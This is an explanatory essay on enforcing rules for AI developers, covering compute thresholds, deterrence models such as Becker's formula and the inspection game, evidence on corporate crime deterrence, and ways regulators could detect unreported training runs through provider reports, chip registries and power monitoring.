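# Enforcing rules on AI development: monitoring of computing power, investigations, penalties and compute cut-offs

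## What enforcement means and why computing power matters to it

Rules on AI development apply to the companies that build artificial intelligence, not to the people who later use it. Such rules are recent. The European Union and California impose duties on companies that train the most capable AI models, and the United States restricts exports of the chips needed for that training. Enforcement means that a public authority looks for violations, investigates them, and penalises or stops the companies responsible. Much of the thinking about how to do this focuses on computing power, or compute, because leading AI models require an enormous amount of it and it comes from physical machines that an inspector can find and count.

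The idea took its present form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from companies, universities and policy institutes. The paper defines enforcement as "a regulator's capacity to prevent or respond to violations of rules". This is broader than the everyday sense of the word, since it includes both fining a company and refusing to sell it chips that it would have used to break the rules.

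On their account, enforcement builds on two other capacities, visibility and allocation. Visibility is a regulator's knowledge of who is developing advanced AI and with how much compute. Enforcement strictly depends on it, because no court can penalise a violation that nobody has noticed. Allocation is influence over who gets compute in the first place. Enforcement depends on it less, since a regulator can fine a company without controlling any chips, but a regulator with a say over the chip supply can also cut off an offender or withhold chips from a buyer it distrusts. Allocation alone would not be enough, because it requires officials to know in advance who will misbehave, and most large users of compute do a mixture of useful, harmless and occasionally harmful things with it.

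Sastry and colleagues say they reached this scheme by trial and error and that its categories overlap, so it is better read as a way of sorting policies than as a theory. They also credit Hwang, who drew attention in 2018 to the role of compute. Several of the paper's nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call it healthy to suspect bias for this reason, and add that many of the mechanisms in the paper had received only cursory study.

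### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. During training, a computer works through a huge body of text or other data and corrects the weights whenever the model predicts badly. One such computation is called a training run, and it often lasts weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer questions is a separate activity called inference.

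Both activities consist of arithmetic, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures the work in a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow. Dividing the total by the speed gives the time a run will take.

Developers need so many chips because a single one would take far too long to train a leading model. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros), and Sastry and colleagues assume that training uses about 30 percent of that. They estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On those figures, one H100 would take more than two thousand years to train GPT-4, and 20,000 of them would take about 39 days.

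A current rack of chips draws 120 kilowatts and performs about half a billion billion operations a second, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), and 8,000 such racks make up a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build. At the same 30 percent utilisation, a site of that size could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about five hours. Developers have used the extra speed to train larger models. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. Gigawatt sites already exist. The November ranking by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), lists first a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and the developer Anthropic share. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037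 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rent their chips from a compute provider, also known as a cloud provider, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these five for almost all of their compute. For a regulator, this means that both the developer and the compute provider usually know about a large training run.

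### Four properties of compute

Building a model takes compute, data, algorithms (the methods and code for learning from the data) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and they rate each input, along with the finished model, on four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
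| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the judgement of people who were making a case for compute, and they deserve a closer look one at a time.

Frontier training is detectable because it requires thousands of chips in buildings with conspicuous demands for power and cooling, whereas a dataset or an algorithm can sit on an ordinary disk. The claim in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) that developers' chips "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously" is too strong. Sastry and colleagues report attempts to smuggle chips past American export controls, and the use of chips is only partly visible. Epoch AI finds data centres from company announcements, building permits and satellite images that show cooling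 units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. By December 3, 2026, its database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. That is a lot for outsiders with no legal powers, and part of the gap comes from Epoch AI's choice to concentrate on large, recent sites. But its researchers often cannot tell who is using a building, and one building may house many separate jobs, so identifying a particular training run requires other kinds of evidence.

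Compute is excludable because a chip has limited capacity, so work for one user displaces work for another, and whoever holds the chip can shut everyone else out, most crudely by unplugging it. Data and algorithms stop being excludable once they are published, because anyone can easily copy them and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Trained models fall in between, because a developer can keep the weights secret but can't get them back from a thief who has copied them.

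Quantifiability is perhaps the least contested of the four. Inspectors can count chips, and data sheets list the speed of each model. Outsiders can estimate rough totals even without inspection. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presented estimates of the computing capacity that five of the top developers use. Nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's skill. Citation counts, the obvious candidate, vary by field and favour older researchers.

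The supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced class of chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues add that Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of processor most common in AI. The Nvidia figure overstates how concentrated chip design is, because it excludes other types of chips. Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share runs on processors it designed itself. Still, there are few firms at every step, which helps with the other three properties because a regulator has few sets of sales records to check and few suppliers to instruct.

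All of this describes the industry today. As algorithms improve, any given ability takes fewer operations to produce each year and eventually needs less compute than a regulator monitors. Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still come from a handful of very large users as long as more compute keeps producing better models. That reply works if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but much less well if it lies in a fixed ability, such as competent help with designing a pathogen, which would take little compute to produce a few years after it first appeared. Some specialised models already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

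*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers now make models more capable by using more compute while the models answer, which a count of training compute misses. On this view, such counts are still useful as a first screen but are not enough to base regulation on by themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously the sceptics' prediction that spreading training over many sites could make it harder to detect within a decade.

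### One violation, followed through

The rules now in force either place duties on developers or control chips. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models above a compute threshold to run safety evaluations on them, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises California's SB 53 as requiring large developers to be open about their practices, report incidents and make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. American export controls, introduced in October 2022 and changed since, initially barred sales of the chips most useful for AI to Chinese organisations.

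Suppose a law requires developers to notify a regulator before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and to test the resulting model for dangerous abilities. A company rents 50,000 H100 chips for ninety days and notifies nobody.

The compute provider is the first to know how much computing power the customer has rented, because it bills by the chip-hour. Its accounts show 108 million chip-hours, and if providers must report very large customers, the regulator soon has the figure too. That rental amounts to slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 percent utilization, but falls short at 20 percent. The accounts therefore show only the most computation the customer could have used for training on those chips. A rental too small to reach 10²⁶ FLOP rules out a training run of that size, but a large enough rental doesn't prove that one took place.

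It also doesn't show what the chips were doing. They might have been running a chatbot for paying users or simulating the weather. Network traffic provides some evidence, because a cluster of chips that serves users has constant internet traffic, while one that is training a model mostly reads data stored on site. If the chips are heavily used with little outside traffic, and no notification is on file, it is reasonable to suspect unreported training.

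To build a case from the suspicion, the regulator demands evidence from the company, such as training logs, test results and perhaps access to the model itself. The European Commission has been able to use powers of this kind since August 2, 2026. The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists requests for information and documents, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures and fines, roughly in the order a case would need them. If the evidence shows a violation, the regulator imposes a sanction, such as a fine together with an order to carry out the missing tests.

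If the company ignores the order, the regulator can cut off its computing power by instructing the provider to end the rental and chip sellers to refuse new orders. This requires legal authority over firms that have themselves done nothing wrong, and none of the European powers just listed applies to a compute provider.

Any step in this chain can fail. The provider may be in a country with no reporting duty, or the company may divide its rental among several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. Even when everyone cooperates, ninety days is short for an investigation. If the case takes a year, the model will be finished long before the sanction arrives, and taking away 50,000 chips will not delete it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run.

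### Punishing afterwards and preventing beforehand

Fines and criminal charges come after a violation and may deter other companies from committing one. Other measures, such as ordering a company to halt a run in progress or refusing to export chips, prevent a violation or stop it from going further. Withholding compute can do both, since it punishes an offender for the last run and makes the next one harder.

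Governments have often preferred to punish violations after they occur, and for good reason, since the burden falls only on those who broke the rules and officials do not have to guess who will. Sastry and colleagues accept this as the normal approach. They would reserve prevention through compute for harms so large that no company could pay for them. Fines are a weaker deterrent in those cases because a developer can lose no more than it owns, however great the damage. Sastry and colleagues make a related argument about theft. Once criminals or a hostile state have stolen a model, they can run it in secret and have little reason to fear a regulator's penalties, so rules that apply only to the use of models come too late. The paper therefore argues for regulating development as well.

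Prevention also has drawbacks. Governments cannot reliably monitor what buyers do with chips, so export controls apply to whole countries and organisations and block harmless research along with the uses that caused concern. Control over compute is also power over an important economic resource. Officials could abuse that power, and large companies could try to turn it against their rivals. Sastry and colleagues would therefore limit such measures to industrial-scale compute and subject them to legal safeguards. They also discuss building limits into the chips themselves, which might allow more precise control, but they describe the technology as unproven.

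Wrongly cutting off a company's computing power is also harder to repair than wrongly fining it. A company that wins its appeal against a fine gets the money back, but one that has wrongly lost its chips for six months cannot recover the time. A regulator should therefore require stronger evidence to cut off a training run than to fine a company for one, but it will usually have less evidence because the run is still going on.

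## When a penalty deters: the probability of being caught and the cost of it

A company that is thinking of breaking a rule can weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if the regulator found out, and discount the loss by its chance of getting away with it. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, built a theory of law enforcement on that comparison. On this theory, people offend when they expect more from the offence than the same time and money would bring them elsewhere. For a company that cares only about its average return, the condition for obeying a rule is

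g < p(F + L)

where g is the gain from breaking the rule, p the probability of a sanction, F the sanction in money, and L any other loss that comes with it, such as customers who leave. Becker had no separate L because he converted every kind of punishment into a single sum. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list reputation separately, which is useful when a regulator can set the fine but not the publicity.

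Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion can earn an extra $500 million by skipping a legally required safety test and releasing a model earlier. A fine of $1 million, similar to the Californian maximum, would not deter it even if the fine were certain, since the company would still come out $499 million ahead. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, similar to the European maximum, is $1.5 billion, which deters if the probability of being caught is more than one third. If the regulator also suspends the company's access to compute, and this costs the company another $1 billion, the total loss is $2.5 billion and the probability need only exceed one fifth.

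Even a probability of one fifth is harder to reach than it looks, because several steps must succeed before a sanction takes effect. If the regulator has an even chance of noticing the violation, a two-in-three chance of proving it and a three-in-four chance of defending the penalty in court, the probability of a sanction is one in four. At that probability, the fine alone has an expected cost of $375 million, which is too low to deter the violation. Adding the suspension raises the expected cost to $625 million, which is enough.

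Darapaneni and colleagues work through a similar case under India's data-protection law. In their example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the assumed reputational loss is 1 billion. The company should comply if the combined probability of a breach and a sanction is above 2.9 percent. They conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That follows from their numbers, because the fine is 25 times the cost of complying. In the AI example the fine is only three times the gain, so its size still matters a good deal.

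Becker's own conclusion favours large fines, because detection costs money whereas a fine mostly transfers it from the offender to the government. If offenders care only about the average fine they can expect, a government can halve the probability of detection p, double the fine F and get the same deterrence for less money. Taken literally, this means catching almost no offenders and ruining the few who are caught. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes an extension by Malik (1990) in which violators can spend money on avoiding detection. This weakens the case for huge fines, since a company will spend more on hiding its violations when the fine is larger.

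### When the regulator also has a choice

In Becker's model, the government sets p, the probability of being caught, but a real regulator repeatedly decides whether an audit is worthwhile, and companies try to predict its decisions. Game theorists model this as the inspection game. The company chooses whether to comply and the regulator chooses whether to audit, neither knowing the other's choice in advance. An audit costs the regulator c. If the audit catches a violation, the regulator gains B and the company pays a penalty F.

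| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Company violates | Company: g − F; regulator: B − c | Company: g; regulator: 0 |
| Company complies | Company: 0; regulator: −c | Company: 0; regulator: 0 |

If F is larger than g and B is larger than c, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the regulator always audited, the company would comply, the audits would find nothing and the regulator would do better to stop. Once it stopped, the company would violate and the regulator would do better to resume auditing. The only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, is a mixed one in which both act unpredictably. The company is indifferent between complying and violating when the audit rate times F equals g, so the audit rate is g/F. The regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the violation rate times B equals c, so the violation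 rate is c/B.

In this version of the game, the size of the fine has no effect on how often the company violates the rules. If the company gains $500 million from a violation and the fine is $1.5 billion, the regulator audits one third of the time. Doubling the fine reduces this to one sixth. If an audit costs $2 million and catching a violation is worth $20 million to the regulator, the company violates the rules 10 percent of the time under either fine. The company's gain doesn't affect the violation rate either. Spengler (2012) attributes this version of the game to the political scientist George Tsebelis, and *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats the result as a serious problem for deterrence policy.

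The result depends on the strong assumptions that the regulator gains from catching violators but not from deterring them, and that its gain from a catch doesn't grow with the fine. If an agency keeps part of the fine or wins prestige from large cases, B rises with F and the violation rate c/B falls. The 2025 paper questions a further assumption, that the players are at equilibrium, and instead uses evolutionary game theory to follow finite populations of inspectors and potential offenders. The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. In Spengler's model of bribery, a higher penalty on the person offering the bribe increases overall corruption, while a higher penalty on the official reduces it.

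For policy, the most important assumption is that the regulator cannot commit to an audit rate. If it could announce a rate slightly above g/F and be believed, the company would always comply. Higher fines would let the regulator achieve this with fewer audits, so Becker's trade-off between fines and audits would hold again. But the regulator would have to keep paying for audits that find nothing, and it would have a reason to stop at every budget round.

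A legislature can remove that temptation by making audits compulsory. India's data-protection rules, for example, require the most significant data holders to undergo an independent audit every year. How much this helps depends on how thorough the audits are. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an examined control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding any particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three. In the AI example, 32 percent would fall just short of the one third needed for the fine alone to deter. The chance over three audits would be well above it, provided the evidence still existed.

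### Certainty and severity in practice

Most tests of these ideas concern street crime. In *Deterrence*, a review of that research, Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and their findings on whether severity deters are mixed.

One study looked at California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction brings a sentence of 25 years or more. It compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group facing the long sentence, though the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. A study of longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, found no effect. Two others found no convincing drop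 in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts take over. In the remaining study, a randomised trial, the threat of a short but imminent spell in jail made people who had not paid court fines much more likely to pay them. Nagin concludes that a penalty has to hurt, but that making an already heavy one heavier achieves little.

The evidence on whether a higher chance of being caught deters people comes mainly from policing. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations but not others, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. A visible officer prevents the offence without arresting anyone, and Nagin thinks most of the deterrent effect of policing works this way. He found no comparable evidence that better investigations after an offence deter crime, and his conclusion does not extend to the probability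 of later steps in a case, such as conviction.

It is doubtful how far this applies to companies. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and an unreported training run is more like fraud. The NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Department of Justice, attributes the weak effect of severity partly to criminals' limited knowledge of the penalties for specific crimes. A frontier developer has lawyers who know the penalties exactly, so severity may deter companies more than it deters burglars.

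Direct evidence on companies is limited. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies of laws, penalties and regulation, and calculated average effects where enough of them were comparable. The results below are from comparisons of companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending.

| Measure tested | Type of effect | Number of effects | Average | 95% confidence interval |
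|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.02 | −0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
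| Several measures together | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone has no reliable effect on corporate offending. Regulatory policy has a large effect or none, depending on how researchers measured it. Combinations of measures do deter, but the correlation is 0.11, which accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Simpson and colleagues found stronger deterrence in the less rigorous studies, so the true effects may be smaller. They could also be larger, because regulators tend to inspect and fine the worst companies, which would make enforcement look useless even where it works.

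*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by the same team, used 80 effects from 58 studies and again found that only combinations of measures worked consistently, for both individuals and companies. It recommends regular inspections combined with some cooperation or education. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime policies, rates strategies for deterring corporate crime "Ineffective" in its entry *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, based on the 2014 figures. But the entry cites the 18 unfavourable results on regulatory policy and omits both the eight favourable ones and the combined measures, so the rating is stronger than the data support.

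None of this shows what a billion-dollar fine would do, because the studies mostly describe weak enforcement. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Better data would help, but Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, point out that the United States has no national database of corporate offences and that its research agencies prefer to fund work on street crime.

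### A ladder of sanctions

The finding that mixtures work best fits a theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They proposed that regulators arrange their sanctions in a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom. A company that ignores advice gets a formal warning, then a civil fine, then a criminal charge, and finally loses its licence to operate. The regulator moves to harsher sanctions when the company resists and returns to milder ones when it cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid because companies know that the regulator can impose the harsher sanctions.

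The ladder keeps F in the formula low for a first lapse and raises it steeply for defiance. This saves money, since a warning needs far less proof than a prosecution, and it avoids treating an honest mistake as a crime. The meta-analyses offer only indirect support for the ladder, because a study of several measures used together does not show that using them in a particular order helps. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) welcomed the 2016 analysis as long overdue but acknowledged the limits of the studies behind most of its tests.

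For AI developers, the lower steps might be a request for information and a deadline for missing tests, and the top step a compute cut-off. The scheme assumes that the regulator and the company will meet many times and that no single violation is disastrous. It works well for late paperwork but badly for a developer that needs to break the rule only once to gain a decisive lead, because a gentle first response would barely penalize that violation. The threat of the top step must also be believable, and a leading AI company will know if its country's officials would never really shut it down.

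### Harm larger than the company

In the formula, a company's assets put a ceiling on F + L. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a new model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million, even if a court is certain to hold it responsible. It will therefore decline to spend $300 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, although this would spare everyone else more than thirty times that amount in expected losses.

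Larger fines after a disaster do not help, because the company could not pay them. A regulator can instead fine the company for skipping a precaution, before anything goes wrong. A $20 billion company can easily pay a $1.5 billion fine, and the threat of that fine makes a precaution costing $300 million worthwhile if the chance of being caught without it is above one fifth. This is a good reason for AI laws to require tests and reports instead of relying on liability for the damage.

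The ceiling also limits how far enormous fines can make up for rare detection, as Becker proposed. If the company worth $20 billion stands to gain $500 million from a violation, p must be more than 2.5 percent to deter it, even if the penalty takes everything the company has. Where fines depend on turnover, the problem is worse for young companies. A developer with a turnover of $200 million would be fined at most $6 million under a 3 percent cap, while investors might value a head start on its competitors at $600 million.

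### Races between developers

Competition raises g, the gain from breaking the rule. The $500 million in the example counts only the extra sales from an earlier release. If arriving first also decides which company attracts the best staff and the next round of investment, the gain might be $2 billion. The fine and suspension together would then deter only if p were above 80 percent. If the gain were $3 billion, they would not deter even a company that was certain to be caught.

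A company's gain also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. A developer that believes the others are skipping their tests expects to fall behind if it complies, and the others may believe the same about it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe industry self-regulation as a game with two stable outcomes, in which firms either all govern themselves well or all do so badly. Enforcement can move an industry from the bad outcome to the good one, and they suggest starting with the most visible firms because others imitate them. This is more promising for AI than for most industries because there are so few frontier developers. The approach fails if a serious rival is outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

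A sanction can also reduce g directly. If a company gains four months by skipping a test and the regulator then keeps the model off the market for four months, the company loses most of that advantage. The regulator does not have to estimate what the advantage was worth, as it would to set a large enough fine. But the company keeps any head start it has given its own researchers in the meantime.

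### Staying just inside the rule

The formula assumes that the company breaks the rule. A company may instead comply with the rule's wording and still keep most of what it would gain by breaking it. The probability of being caught, p, is then zero, so no fine is large enough to deter it.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove when a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can design rules that keep out failing providers and admit the rest. Such rules are possible only if every random mixture of failing models also fails and a technical condition on borderline cases holds. Many natural rules don't meet the first condition. Suppose a rule requires a model to score at least 70 percent on each of two tasks. One model scores 95 and 50, another scores 50 and 95, and both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of them at random scores 72.5 on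 both tasks and passes, though neither model has improved. The regulator can prevent this by tightening the rule, but the tighter rule will also exclude some providers that honestly comply.

Precise rules may also make it easier for companies to learn how far they can go without breaking them. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms under a rule that capped how risky their conduct could be. In each of 240 periods, the firms chose among seven strategies, from exceeding the standard to openly violating it. They learned by trial and error which strategies paid, and copied profitable competitors. The study compared a vague rule with one precise enough for a computer to apply, using 30 runs for each.

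Under the vague rule, 36.7 percent of firms ended up just inside the limit, and an index of harm to consumers was 0.175. Under the machine-readable rule, these figures rose to 41.1 percent and 0.202. Letting the regulator adjust the rule over time reduced harm to 0.194 but hardly changed the share of firms just inside the limit. A design meant to resist gaming varied the audits at random and added a check on outcomes, which led to a review when harm was high even if the firm was formally compliant. With the same expected number of audits, this design reduced the share of firms just inside the limit to 38.0 percent and harm to 0.177. Most of the reduction in harm came from the outcome check, since a third more audits without it left harm at 0.196.

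In the simulation, 55.5 percent of firms' choices were open violations under low penalties and a fixed machine-readable rule. High penalties cut that to 48.5 percent. Under the design that resisted gaming, the share was 42.9 percent with low penalties and 31.0 percent with high ones, so better detection with low penalties reduced open violations more than high penalties alone.

These numbers come from a simulation of invented firms, and its assumptions produce part of the result. It assumes that strategies close to the limit cost less and do more harm, and that firms copy one another more readily when the rule is more precise. When Xufeng He made only the measurement more precise and left the other assumptions at their vague-rule values, crowding was 37.6 percent, barely above the level under the vague rule. The simulation shows how gaming could arise but does not estimate how common it would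 be.

A compute threshold is about as precise as a rule can get, so a developer can plan to stay just below it. If duties apply above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can avoid those duties with a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The equivalent of the outcome check would be to test what the finished model can do, however little compute was used to train it. Xufeng He advises that such a check should normally lead to a review rather than automatic liability, and that regulators should use randomness only to choose whom to inspect, not to vary what the law requires.

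## What a regulator can see of chips, training runs and their use

The chance of catching an unreported training run depends on how much a regulator can find out without the developer's help, which so far is very little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compared the European Union, the United States and Britain in April 2026 and found that all three relied on developers to report their own compute figures. To check those figures, a regulator has to learn how much compute each company uses, and then what the chips are doing.

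### Thresholds and the duty to notify

A compute threshold determines which developers have to report. The EU AI Act sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced by the news site PPC Land (2025), the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds that figure. Systemic risks are risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant impact on the European market.

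California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, ten times as much. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found the same figure in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The treaty proposals they reviewed mostly set lower thresholds, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about three hundred times the lowest of these. The European Act, the order and the bill all let officials revise the threshold as training methods improve.

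Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the European threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The developer may argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the Commission learns of such a model from someone else, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, but it has no equivalent duty to announce a training run.

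### From chips to operations

The compute in a training run is a product of four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. If a developer uses 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about three times the European threshold and less than a third of the Californian one. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach each threshold on the same assumptions.

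| Chips | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

These times are so short that notice after the fact can come too late. If a developer with 100,000 chips waits until it crosses the European threshold and then takes the full two weeks to notify, the Commission learns of the run on day 17. By then the developer has used 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times the threshold. With a million chips, the whole run might be over. A regulator that wants to see test plans before a model exists, or to be able to halt a run, needs notice before training starts.

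The words about when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold matter more than the two-week deadline for giving notice. Developers reserve chips and plan a run well before they begin it, so they normally know in advance roughly how much compute it will take. But to punish late notice, a regulator must prove what the developer knew and when, which is harder than proving how many chips it used.

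The formula's estimates are uncertain because outsiders have to guess the utilisation, and because a chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it represents numbers. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose cores, but 624 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers in its specialised ones. A rule that counts only operations on numbers with a fractional part would miss the whole-number operations. Executive Order 14110 avoided this gap by counting both.

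### Sales records and a chip registry

Few companies sell AI chips, so a regulator looking for large users could start with the sellers' records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to examine how many chips could be traced this way. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

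A million chips is five percent of the total, but if they were as fast as H100s and in one place, they could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. One percent of them could pass the European threshold in a month. Sales records also don't show where chips are. At the time of those figures, Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, although its coverage has grown since. The first buyer may also have resold the chips, rented them out or smuggled them abroad.

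A chip registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and location, starting at the factory, and owners would have to keep it up to date by reporting each sale or move. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and check its chips against the list, and the owner would have to explain where any missing chips went. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a registry, but it remains a proposal.

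A registry would work best for chips not yet made. Owners would have to declare the millions of chips that already exist, and owners with something to hide would have the strongest reason not to. Chips with a built-in way to verify their location would make false entries harder.

### Reports from compute providers

A compute provider knows how many chip-hours it bills a customer for, which type of chip the customer rents and how the chips are connected. The provider's records are hard for the customer to falsify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes them as a monitoring tool that regulators could use today.

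Under Executive Order 14110, the United States briefly required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order also required reports on computing clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes the episode as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, but nobody tested whether the reports were complete or whether they would have exposed a company that lied.

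In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce also proposed that American compute providers verify their foreign customers' identities, a know-your-customer check like those banks carry out. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order a year later.

Provider reports do not cover a developer that owns its data centres, unless the rule also applies to owners, as the American order did. They also miss rentals abroad and customers that split their work among providers. If a customer splits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four providers, each sees 2.5 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold.

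*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits Egan and Heim with suggesting that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold. A warning at one quarter would catch this customer. It would also flag many companies that never come near the threshold, and it would still miss a customer with forty accounts under different names. The regulator would need to combine the reports from all the providers and find out which accounts belong to the same customer.

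### Electricity use

Chips need power wherever they are and whoever owns them. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asks how small a computing site could be and still stand out in American grid data. The test case is a site with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each chip, with its server and fans, draws about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds roughly 60 percent. The site therefore draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households.

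Such small sites matter because a developer could spread one training run over many of them. At 40 percent utilisation, about 200 sites could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and about 2,000 could reach 10²⁶. These figures leave out the extra compute that training over slow connections requires.

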